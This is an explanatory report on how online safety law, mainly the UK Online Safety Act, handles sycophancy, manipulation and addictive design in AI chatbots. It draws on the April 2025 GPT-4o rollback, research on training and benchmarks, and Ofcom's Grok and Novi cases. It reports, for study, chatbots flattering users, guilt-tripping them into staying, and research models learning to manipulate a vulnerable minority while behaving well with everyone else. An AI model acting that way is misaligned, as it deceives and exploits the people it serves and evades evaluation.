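# Sycophancy, manipulation and addictive design in AI chatbots: what online safety law covers

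## The three design features and how online safety laws work

AI chatbots are programs that hold conversations in ordinary language. People use them for homework, office work, advice and sometimes company. Some products, such as Replika and Character.AI, simulate a friend or partner with a lasting personality, but many people also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT. Online safety law requires internet services to protect their users from harm. Legislators wrote most of it with social media and search engines in mind, and it is poorly suited to three features of chatbots: sycophancy, manipulation and addictive design.

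### Sycophancy, manipulation and addictive design

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. For example, a student might paste in an essay that dates the French Revolution to 1848 and ask whether it is ready to hand in. If the chatbot replies, "It's superb, I wouldn't change a word," the student is pleased but loses marks for the wrong date. The tendency comes largely from training, and the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, describes the process as entangled with what makes these models useful.

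Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. Open persuasion, by reasons and evidence, does not count, even when it succeeds. Suppose a user hesitates over a paid upgrade to a self-help chatbot. The chatbot would be persuading her if it listed what the upgrade includes and costs, but manipulating her if it replied, "People who are serious about getting better don't usually stop here," because that plays on her shame and gives her nothing to assess.

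Addictive design means features that lead people to use a service more, or more compulsively, than they intend. For example, a user says he ought to sleep, and the chatbot replies, "Before you go, there's one thing about your dream I haven't told you." Round-the-clock availability and unprompted notifications can have the same effect. Heavy use alone does not meet the definition, because some people intend it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction using the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. Giving him one serves his immediate desire but works against his considered one.

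The three features often occur together in companion chatbots, which companies design or people use for sustained social or emotional interaction. Such a chatbot might agree with whatever its user writes, open each evening with "I missed you" and meet every goodbye with "Can't you stay a little longer?" The agreement is sycophantic, the claim of having missed someone plays on the user's sense of obligation, and the plea prolongs the session. Knox and colleagues cite similar reports, including Replika users who felt guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion, and companions whose messages described them as hurt by a user's departure or afraid of it. They list optimising a system for engagement as one possible cause, and note that the developers of XiaoIce, a Chinese companion chatbot, explicitly did this. They offer these causal links as hypotheses for testing.

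A chatbot can also have one of these features without the others. It can end a conversation with a one-line sycophantic answer, or manipulate someone into a purchase without keeping them in the conversation any longer. So a rule against one feature may not cover the other two.

Several laws now mention a related harm, emotional dependency, which means relying on a chatbot for emotional support to a degree that harms the user or displaces other relationships. It is unclear how often this happens. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) warns against treating attachment to a chatbot as an illness. Users mostly know that they are talking to software, loneliness does not reliably predict intense use, and companion chatbots often supplement human relationships instead of replacing them. The paper still considers the risk serious enough to regulate, because there are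 signs of extreme dependency and isolation in cases where families blame chatbots for a death.

### How many people use chatbots, and for what

On 24 November 2026, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, published *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, based on an August and September survey of 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents. Of the children who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Among those users, 53% had used one for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to, according to *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) by Children of the Digital Age, an Irish online safety education group. *Teenagers now rely on AI chatbots for decisions, survey says* (2026, title translated from Bengali), a bdnews24.com news story, adds that 35% of child users talked to a chatbot every day and that slightly more than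 a third of 13- to 17-year-olds had done role-play with one.

Slightly fewer adults than children use AI chatbots. In the same story, 64% of 2,081 adults in Great Britain were recent users, 12% reported conversations with AI characters and 8% reported use for mental health. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) suggests that this kind of use is growing among adults.

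Nine per cent of child users is about 7% of all the online children in the sample. This may be an underestimate, because the answer depends heavily on how the question is worded. eSafety, the Australian online safety regulator, found that 54% of children who had ever used an AI companion or assistant had done so for "companion-type purposes". That category included asking for advice about physical health (33%) or what to do in a situation (33%), and chatting about feelings or challenges (22%). A child who asks a chatbot how to win back a friend would count in the Australian figure but might well not tick Ofcom's box for company. Neither figure measures harm, or how many people use chatbots more than they mean to.

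### Laws built around content

Legislators based online safety laws on how harm happens on social media and search, where somebody publishes something, a service carries or recommends it, and somebody else sees it. The laws apply to particular types of service. The law firm RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* says that the UK's Online Safety Act, for instance, covers services where users share content with each other, search services and pornography services. The laws also list types of content, some illegal and some harmful to children, and require each company to assess and reduce the risk that its users will encounter that content.

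The assessment comes first because a company has to understand how harm could occur on its platform before it can choose suitable protections, as Ofcom explained when it announced that Snapchat had improved its own assessment. The assessment takes into account a service's features and user base, so these laws do consider design, but mainly as a way that listed content reaches people.

The tools also reflect a focus on content. The Act requires Ofcom to report at least every three years on content that harms children, and *Report on content harmful to children* (2026) was the first such report. The measures in Ofcom's *Online Safety* statement on additional protections include hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known terrorist material, and sanctions against users who upload illegal content. Neither measure is much use against a chatbot that flatters each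 user politely in newly written text.

Early plans for the UK regime aimed at a wider duty of care, a general obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, not limited to a fixed list of harms. Fraser and colleagues say that pressure for certainty about liability turned this duty into a set of fairly specific rules, and that a company that follows them gains protection.

### Content rules, design rules and slow harm

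A content rule is a legal duty about particular outputs, such as illegal material or material encouraging self-harm. A design rule covers how a company builds a service and how the service behaves, regardless of what any single output contains. Both can address the same danger. For example, a content rule would forbid replies that encourage suicide, while a design rule might forbid building a companion chatbot that steers distressed users away from their families. A single transcript can be enough to prove a breach of the content rule, but an investigator would probably need many transcripts, test results or the company's own documents to prove a breach of the design rule.

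Content rules work least well against harm that builds up over time. In an example from Children of the Digital Age, a child repeatedly asks a chatbot to settle disagreements with friends. If this went on for six weeks, all thirty of the chatbot's replies could be sensible, yet by the end the child might have stopped raising anything with the friends. An official who read the replies one at a time would find nothing to remove. Any harm would lie in the repetition, in the conversations that the replies displaced, and in the fact that no reply suggested talking to the friend.

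A content-based law needs an item that someone can define in advance and then detect or block, but slow harm involves no such item. "I'm always here for you" may comfort a user on the first evening and deepen a dependency on the fiftieth, and a filter that blocked the sentence would block it both times. Drafters cannot easily list harmful sequences either, because the effect depends on who is reading and what else is going on in that person's life. Fraser and colleagues' main objection to relying on content moderation is that dependency and the reinforcement of unhealthy beliefs emerge gradually, in private, through patterns. Ofcom also raises this possibility in *Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a discussion paper on AI companions published with the survey.

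Some experimental support comes from research on a related problem, extremism. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies extremism, ran 180 test conversations of up to ten prompts across ten AI systems and examined 1,800 replies on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. Children of the Digital Age's *How AI Chatbots Could Shape Children's Beliefs and Behaviour* (2026) summarises the results. About one in thirty replies from mainstream systems were classed as high-risk, dedicated companions did worse than general assistants, and potentially harmful replies became more likely as conversations went on. These replies tended to reinforce conspiracy theories and seldom encouraged violence directly. A test that checks the answer to a single harmful question would therefore miss part of the risk. But ten prompts are far fewer than a user might send in six weeks,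 and the researchers were measuring extremist belief, so the study provides little evidence about how fast dependency grows or in whom.

Design rules can cover a pattern of behavior, but they are harder to draft. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) at Cambridge pointed out that constant availability, emotional mimicry and perfect recall make companions comforting but also prone to create dependency. A rule strict enough to prevent the dependency may also remove the comfort. For technical groundwork, Tech Policy Press' *Intimate functionality* directs regulators to a recommended practice on emulated empathy in general-purpose AI, which the engineering standards body IEEE published in June 2026. The article's author chaired the group that produced it. The practice is not binding unless a law or contract adopts it.

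### Three kinds of measure

Although the drafting problem remains, American states introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and enacted 16 of them, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *AI Chatbots* (2026). Fraser and colleagues compared the rules of Australia, New York and California with OpenAI's safety policies and sorted the measures into three kinds.

"Locks and blocks" limit access and content. Locks keep some people out, usually by checking age, while blocks stop certain outputs, such as encouragement of suicide or sexual material involving children. Regulators know these tools well from regulating pornography and film, and the authors regard them as necessary. They do little to protect an adult whose chatbot never produces anything forbidden.

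Relational measures are design rules for the relationship that develops between a user and a chatbot over time. The mildest is a periodic reminder that the user is talking to software. Reminders are easy to add and may help some people, but many users already know this and feel attached anyway. More ambitious measures include monitoring for signs of emotional reliance, or moving a distressed user to a less emotive model or towards a person. These measures can also upset users, who reported emotional loss when Replika changed its product to try to curb over-dependency.

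Accountability processes apply to the company rather than to the chatbot's conversations. They include written risk assessments, complaint channels, annual reports to a regulator and a right for injured users to sue. Without these processes, outsiders have little way of knowing whether a promised safeguard exists. However, companies may still complete the paperwork without changing anything.

Fraser and colleagues judge that none of the four regimes combined all three kinds properly, and that even a good combination would still be limited to the harms somebody had thought to list. They therefore want to add an open-ended duty of care. Companies would object that they could not tell in advance what satisfied it, and Britain narrowed its version because of roughly the same objection. Fraser and colleagues suggest that courts could set limits through familiar ideas such as reasonableness, but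 leave the full theory to later work.

### Four questions for any law

Whether a given law reaches a flattering, manipulative or compulsive chatbot depends on four things.

Service scope means whether the law applies to the chatbot at all. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, a chatbot falls outside the UK Act if it talks to only one user at a time, does not search the web, does not let users share content with each other and cannot generate pornographic content. How much the chatbot flatters its users does not affect this.

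Harm coverage refers to whether a law that applies to a chatbot also covers a particular feature or harm. For example, a law can cover a chatbot's illegal content but not its flattery. The Open Data Institute found nothing in UK regulation that neatly covers sycophancy.

Protection for adults needs separate consideration because many of the strongest duties protect only children. There is good reason to put children first, since they are still learning how relationships work. But Fraser and colleagues list the deaths of a Belgian father as well as teenagers, without claiming that chatbots caused them. They prefer to see vulnerability as a condition that people move in and out of through illness, isolation or grief, none of which an age check detects. However, adults have a stronger claim than children to choose their own company, and a rule written for the most vulnerable users would also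 restrict everyone else.

The last difficulties are enforcement and proof. Sir Ian Cheshire, Ofcom's chair, told MPs in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026) that until a code exists, a regulator cannot measure a company's response against it and so cannot get to enforcement. Evidence is also hard to collect. Ofcom's *Research on AI chatbot, social media and video sharing platforms* (2026) describes checking social media through fictional accounts for children aged 13 to 17, which let researchers observe what each service recommends. This works for a feed because it shows its content to whoever opens the account. To observe a dependency on a chatbot forming, a researcher would have to keep up the fiction for weeks, and the invented child still could not become dependent. Records of real conversations would be better evidence, but they are private and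 the companies hold them. *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, similarly argues that existing enforcement mechanisms do not fit these harms well, especially where the damage is psychological.

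## The sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered users and, as the company later admitted, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two explanations, so the public knows more about this case than about most failed product updates.

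### The release and the rollback

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. Staff spent the weekend monitoring usage and feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as they wanted. Late that night they edited the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

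OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Its second explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail. The update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal (a score that steers training) based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it called this an early assessment.

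OpenAI had tested the model before release. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. None of OpenAI's pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, whereas here the people at risk were ordinary users who had asked for advice. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results, despite the testers' unease, and later called that the wrong decision.

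OpenAI voluntarily committed to adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, letting problems with a model's personality block a release even when A/B test results were good, and announcing subtle updates as well as large ones.

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Because so many people complained, it restored the model within days for paying customers, some of whom were attached to the warmth that others had found excessive. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

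### How training on approval produces sycophancy

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then train it on examples of good answers written by people or other models. The next stage, reinforcement learning, matters most for sycophancy. The model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI says its signals are meant to measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it.

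The balance between these signals can decide which answer wins. Suppose the answer to the student from the previous section, whose essay dates the French Revolution to 1848, is scored on only two signals, accuracy and approval. A frank answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9 (these numbers are invented). If accuracy counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 0.80 to 0.58. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. Training would then push the model towards flattery, although nobody had asked for it and neither signal had changed. OpenAI thinks roughly this happened when its new signals reduced the influence of the old one.

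Users tend to approve of answers that agree with them, partly because they often cannot tell whether an answer is right. The student made the mistake in the essay because they did not know the date. The rating also comes before the consequences, since the student clicks thumbs-up straight away and loses the marks a week later. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as ones that may "exploit quirks in the human evaluators to look preferable" without giving better answers.

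Researchers had documented the mechanism well before the update. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five leading assistants across four kinds of writing task. It also found that, in the human ratings developers use for training, raters were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both the raters and the automated scoring models trained on their ratings sometimes scored a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

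In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams and colleagues studied feedback from users rather than paid raters. They trained models on simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable in this way, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An average score from an A/B test is therefore weak evidence of safety, since a model could treat 98% of testers well and still have learned to exploit the rest. Because the users were simulated, the result does not show how often this happens in real products.

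### Measuring sycophancy in current models

In early tests, researchers told a model about a user's views and checked whether its answers moved towards them. Later, they checked whether a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected. This method works well for arithmetic but badly for personal advice, where there is often no agreed answer. *ELEPHANT*, a benchmark for social sycophancy, avoids this problem by presenting both sides of the same moral conflict. A model that tells each party they are in the right must be wrong at least once. According to *When the market asks no price*, models told both parties they were right in 48% of cases.

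Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent 60 standard messages to 102 models from 17 companies. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning, and the researchers counted the points for and against that leaning in the reply. Every model gave more points in favour, including current ones such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but there was no significant trend since 2024. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), which followed three generations of Google's Gemini, found that sycophancy rose in the second and then fell back to about where it had started. The problem has therefore persisted for well over a year after the April update, though it does not seem to be getting steadily worse.

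The choice of test can change which model looks most sycophantic. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed about 760,000 short exchanges with eleven frontier models. In each one, the model had answered an arithmetic problem or a moral question about whether somebody's action was wrong, and the user then pushed back. When the user asserted the opposite verdict on a moral question, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38 percentage points more often than in the same exchange without pushback. When the user only questioned the verdict, the increase was 5 points. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with increases of 13 and 22 points. Across ten of the models, the rankings from the two kinds of pushback were almost unrelated.

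Huang and Zhang also found that the effect of pressure was about 40 points larger on questions where a model's answers already varied from one attempt to the next. Many of the dilemmas that people bring to a chatbot are probably of this sort, so an average over mostly easy questions would understate the risk. One model, Anthropic's Opus 5, showed no shift on the moral questions, which suggests that developers can largely remove this form of sycophancy. The result is weaker evidence about other forms, because a model might hold its verdict under pressure and still praise users' poems regardless of quality.

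A third approach is to ask people how a chatbot came across in conversation. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) has them rate it for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Raters easily distinguished highly sycophantic chatbots from less sycophantic ones, but users may not notice sycophancy in conversations about their own lives, where they have more reason to believe the praise.

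### What sycophantic advice does to people

The most detailed evidence on personal advice comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026). The study first compared eleven models, including GPT-4o, with people. The models responded to 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be at fault in all 2,000 cases, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful or dishonest actions, which included forging a supervisor's signature.

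The paper's headline figure, that models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, appears to be in percentage points. On the general advice questions, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The paper plots the models' average as a difference of 48% from that baseline, which would put them at around 87%.

Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University criticized the baseline in a letter to *Science*, which the blog Simanaitis Says (2026) quotes. Meng argued that highly rated online comments may not reflect how people behave face to face, where they flatter each other too. This is a fair point, since a friend would probably be kinder in person than strangers on a forum. Cheng and colleagues got similar results with paid online raters as the baseline, but those raters are also strangers.

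They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dilemma where the forum had found the person at fault, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

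| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | 804 | +2.07 points (62%) | −1.34 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, stated author varied | 801 | +1.55 points (43%) | −1.04 points (21%) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The figures compare people who got the sycophantic reply with people who got the critical one. The effects were smallest in the live chat, the closest of the three to real use. Half a point on a seven-point scale is modest, but it followed a single conversation. In their messages to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants in the critical group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% in the sycophantic group.

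Participants nonetheless rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher for quality, trusted the sycophantic model more, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it had only agreed with them.

A neutral, machine-like tone did not reduce sycophancy's effect on people's judgement. Telling people that the reply came from an AI made them trust it less, but did not reduce the effect either. A legal requirement to remind users that they are talking to software, the mildest of the relational measures, would therefore probably do little about sycophancy.

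Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments compared an endorsing chatbot with a critical one and had no neutral condition. Part of the gap may therefore come from the critical chatbot making people more contrite. The experiments also had no group that used no chatbot.

Conlon and Schwardmann did include one, and their results were more reassuring. They gave 1,500 people a series of economic decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give away, and asked which way each person was leaning. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot, some talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, and the rest decided alone. The ordinary chatbot brought people who had started on opposite sides closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, even though about 62% of the points it raised supported the user's leaning. The remaining 38% apparently contained enough useful information to change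 some minds. With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the points supported the user's leaning and the benefit disappeared, but people still did no worse than those who had decided alone. Of 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the two sides to end up further apart, as they would if sycophancy pushed people further in the direction they already favoured.

These findings are compatible with the *Science* paper. Someone choosing an investment wants to get it right and may discount a chatbot's enthusiasm, while someone who has just quarrelled with their sister wants to hear that it was her fault. Sycophancy is probably more harmful after a quarrel, when people are also least likely to ask for a second opinion.

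Less evidence exists about long-term use. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment that assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with the sycophantic chatbot became slightly less satisfied with their real-life social contact than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but they did not spend less time with other people. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. The differences were small, and three weeks is short compared with how long many people have used these products.

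### What users say

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's ChatGPT forum, written between July and December 2025. Compliments at the start of each reply merely irritated many users, but others described harm. One user with health anxiety said that ChatGPT kept the anxiety going by supplying illness statistics on request. Another had believed in a project because ChatGPT praised it, and lost all motivation for it on learning that the praise was indiscriminate. Some users had found ways around the problem, such as asking neutral questions that didn't hint at the answer they hoped for.

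Favourable comments were about as common as unfavourable ones, at roughly 10% and 9% of the discussion. People dealing with trauma or isolation said that validation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis, and a few said it had saved their lives. The percentages are rough because they come from keyword searches of a single forum, but they show that a ban on validation would take away something that some vulnerable people value, even as it protected others.

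### Why it is hard to write a rule against sycophancy

Most sycophantic replies are lawful, and many are harmless. As with slow harm, the wording of a reply rarely shows whether it is harmful. "You did what was right for you" might suit someone who has left a violent partner but not someone who has just humiliated a colleague, and the chatbot often does not know the facts. Rules against false statements would not help much, because flattery can be accurate. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) points out that flattery often works by exaggerating what is true or leaving out faults. It adds that human flatterers usually want something, whereas a model's sycophancy emerges from its training. If a law required proof of intent, that intent would therefore have to be the company's.

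A design rule could instead limit how often a model endorses its users. Cheng and colleagues suggest that regulators require audits of this before release. The drafters would then have to decide how much agreement is too much. The human rate of 39% would not settle this, because it depends on who was asking and who was answering. The drafters would also have to choose a test, and Huang and Zhang's results suggest that a model could pass an audit that used one kind of pushback but give way easily to another.

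Users would also resist a limit. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mainly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them. Users may not want even more sycophancy, since participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found the extra-sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Companies therefore have some reason to avoid the excesses of April 2025, but little commercial reason to make chatbots much less sycophantic than they are now.

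Flattery is also hard to separate from warmth. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* found that people liked chatbots more if they seemed excited and less if they seemed obsequious, while uncritical agreement made almost no difference. If that holds up, a developer could make a model more willing to disagree without making it colder. These are only correlations, however, and people may feel differently about a chatbot's manner once it has told them to apologise to someone.

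Engineers have so far named the problem more explicitly than most legislators. IEEE 7014.1-2026, the recommended practice on emulated empathy mentioned in the previous section, covers sycophancy and "engagement-driven flattery". Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* says that about 70 people drafted its 29 recommendations over 18 months, and presents the document as a benchmark that courts and regulators can cite. IEEE's standards board approved it in February 2026. According to IEEE (2026), it applies to general-purpose AI marketed as a companion, assistant, agent or co-pilot, which would seem to include ChatGPT. In law, it may mainly serve as evidence of what a reasonable company would have done, in disputes where another rule already required reasonable care.

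### The update as a test for the laws that follow

Lawsuits over the deaths of ChatGPT users raise harder questions of causation. The April update is a simpler test because OpenAI has admitted both the behaviour and the gaps in its checks. For example, a 40-year-old woman might have asked ChatGPT on 26 April 2025 whether she should stop speaking to her brother, and got an enthusiastic yes. She would have been an adult who had not signed up for a companion chatbot, and nothing in the reply would have been illegal.

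A law that dealt with her case would have to cover general assistants and protect adults. It would also have to require OpenAI to check for the risk of sycophancy before release, since the update was gone within days and any order to withdraw it would have come too late. A regulator would need access to the A/B test results and the testers' doubts, because otherwise it would have only a collection of friendly replies. OpenAI disclosed this evidence voluntarily, but another company might not.

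## Grok and the UK Online Safety Act

In January 2026, people used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create sexual deepfakes of real people, including children, and shared them on Musk's social network X. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, a week after first contacting the company, but it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service because the Online Safety Act 2023 did not cover this. The Act is also hard to apply to sycophancy, manipulation and addictive design, both because of the same gap and because these practices are mostly lawful.

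### Which chatbots the Act covers

The Act regulates user-to-user services (where users share content with each other), search services (which let people search more than one website or database) and pornography services. The pornography category covers images, video and audio and, according to Ofcom's December 2025 guidance, includes services that publish them through a chatbot.

Even when a chatbot belongs to one of these categories, the Act regulates only some of what it writes. In a February statement on Grok, Ofcom (2026) said that the main safety duties apply to AI-generated content only if users share it with each other or encounter it in or via search results. Pornographic replies that fall outside those duties can still trigger a requirement for age checks.

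| Product | Category | Covered by the main safety duties | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok inside X | User-to-user | Images and text that users share on X | Private replies that nobody shares and that involve no search |
| Standalone Grok | Depends on the feature in use | Answers based on a web search, and anything users can share with each other | Images that it creates without searching and that users cannot share there |
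| ChatGPT with web search | Search | Answers based on a web search | Advice that it writes without searching |
| One-to-one companion app | None, unless it generates pornography | Nothing | The whole conversation |

The Act's duties can apply to only part of a conversation. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT to find divorce solicitors in Leeds, and it searches the web and lists four. He then asks whether he is right to leave his wife, and it answers without searching. The duties apply to the list of solicitors but probably not to the advice about his marriage, where sycophancy could do far more damage.

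Companion apps could also have quite different legal duties from one another, even if they plead with their users in identical words. An app needs age checks if it generates pornographic pictures, but not if its characters only write erotic text, because the pornography rules exclude text on its own. An app that lets users publish characters for other people to talk to is probably a user-to-user service, since one user's creation reaches another.

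There is some doubt about whether the Act covers even chatbots inside social networks. It can treat a bot as a user, but only if the company that runs the service does not control the bot. *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, therefore questions whether the output of a chatbot that the provider controls counts as regulated content. X and xAI belong to the same corporate group, so this doubt could apply to replies that Grok posts from its own account. Ofcom has a stronger case where a person prompted Grok for an image and then shared it.

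### Ofcom's investigations of X and Novi

Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) originally covered X's duties on illegal content and the protection of children. Ofcom sent the company legally binding requests for information. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, Ofcom also announced a behavioural audit of X and of Grok on X, planned for February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom manages.

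On 14 October 2026, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content. It had found that accounts without proof of age could, in certain circumstances, open pornography behind X's age gates. The fault was not directly connected to the reports about Grok, and X fixed it when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then stopped investigating whether X had met its duties to protect children. It made no finding on those duties and may return to them. Nine months into the investigation, it had not issued a provisional decision on the rest of the case, but it aimed to publish another update before the end of the year.

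Six days later, Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, nevertheless told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that X was an early example of a company that had changed its behaviour. X had also made commitments in May on illegal hate and terrorist content. These changes may well have protected users, but they don't settle whether X broke the law over Grok.

Ofcom said that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by standalone Grok "in this case", but that it was still considering whether xAI had broken the rules on age checks for pornography. So Ofcom might have been able to act if a child could see a lawful pornographic image on standalone Grok, but not if an adult used it to make an illegal one. Digital Policy Alert describes the decision more broadly, recording that Ofcom found xAI to be outside its jurisdiction. CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow,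 remarked that understanding Ofcom's decision requires more than a superficial knowledge of the Act.

Ofcom opened the other investigation on 15 January 2026. It concerns Novi Ltd, which runs the companion chatbot service Joi.com. SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026) reports that the service had nearly 6.5 million monthly users worldwide in late 2025, including between 100,000 and 300,000 in the UK. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd's compliance* (2026), the regulator is examining whether the company used highly effective age checks to keep children away from pornography, and whether it carried out and recorded an assessment of children's access to the site. Ofcom's page lists the case as open and gives no findings.

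Neither investigation concerns how a chatbot treats the people allowed to use it. Novi would meet both of the duties at issue if it installed perfect age checks and completed its paperwork, regardless of what its characters said to an adult who wanted to log off.

Ofcom's powers are strong where they apply. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, so a small app with revenue of £5 million could be fined more than three times its revenue. In the most serious cases, a court can order payment companies and advertisers to withdraw from a site, or internet providers to block it. Ofcom can also fine companies that do not answer its information requests accurately, completely and on time. OpenAI published its account of the April 2025 update voluntarily. Ofcom could compel a company to hand over similar test results if they were relevant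 to a duty under the Act, but the Act contains no such duty for sycophancy.

### What a covered chatbot has to do

The illegal content duties took effect in March 2025. A user-to-user service must assess the risk that its users will encounter illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep them from encountering the most serious kinds, and quickly remove illegal content once it knows about it. It must also give users an easy way to report content and complain. Search services have similar duties for their results. In an earlier open letter to companies, Ofcom described measures from its draft codes that would help with generative AI, including making a named person accountable for compliance.

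These duties all depend on a criminal offence. It is not an offence for a chatbot to praise a bad essay or ask a lonely user to keep talking. As Taylor Wessing points out, services have no duty to act on content that does not meet the definition of illegal content.

Even very dangerous replies may not meet the definition, because many offences require intent. Encouraging suicide is a crime in England only if the person intends to encourage it, and a chatbot has no intent in the legal sense. The Act's test for content from a bot therefore depends on the state of mind of the person who can be assumed to control the bot. A company that never wanted its chatbot to encourage suicide would presumably lack that intent. This may explain why lawyers and ministers describe the same material differently. Stephenson Harwood's *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, a law firm's briefing from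 May 2026, gives chatbot replies that encourage suicide as an example of dangerous but lawful content, whereas the government lists them among the illegal content it wants to tackle.

The children's duties followed in July 2025 and apply to services that children are likely to use. They cover three groups of content. Companies must prevent children of any age from encountering the first group, which is pornography and content that promotes suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. They must protect children from the second group, which includes bullying, violent content and dangerous stunts. The third group is any other kind of content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children in the UK.

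This open-ended group is the most promising route to a rule on sycophancy, but it would be difficult. Somebody would first have to define a harmful kind of reply that excludes the encouragement a good teacher gives, and then find evidence of significant harm to many children. The experiments in the previous section found modest effects from single conversations and were not designed to measure harm to children.

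The Act's definition of harm includes cumulative harm, which can arise when someone repeatedly encounters a particular kind of content, or encounters different kinds in combination. A company therefore cannot ignore a series of messages merely because each one is mild. But the harm still has to come from content. In the earlier example, a child asks a chatbot to settle thirty disagreements with friends. All thirty replies were sensible, and it is hard to say what kind of harmful content they would be.

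Addictive design fits the children's duties better. When a user-to-user service assesses risks to children, it must consider features that affect how much they use it, and the Act gives automatic playback as an example. A chatbot's evening notification would seem to count, and so might its repeated requests that users stay. The company must then manage the risks it identifies. Read broadly, this duty would require it to change a feature that kept children up all night, whatever they were looking at. A narrower reading is that time spent matters only because it exposes children to more harmful content. The narrower reading fits the rest of the Act better, but the wording also allows the broader one.

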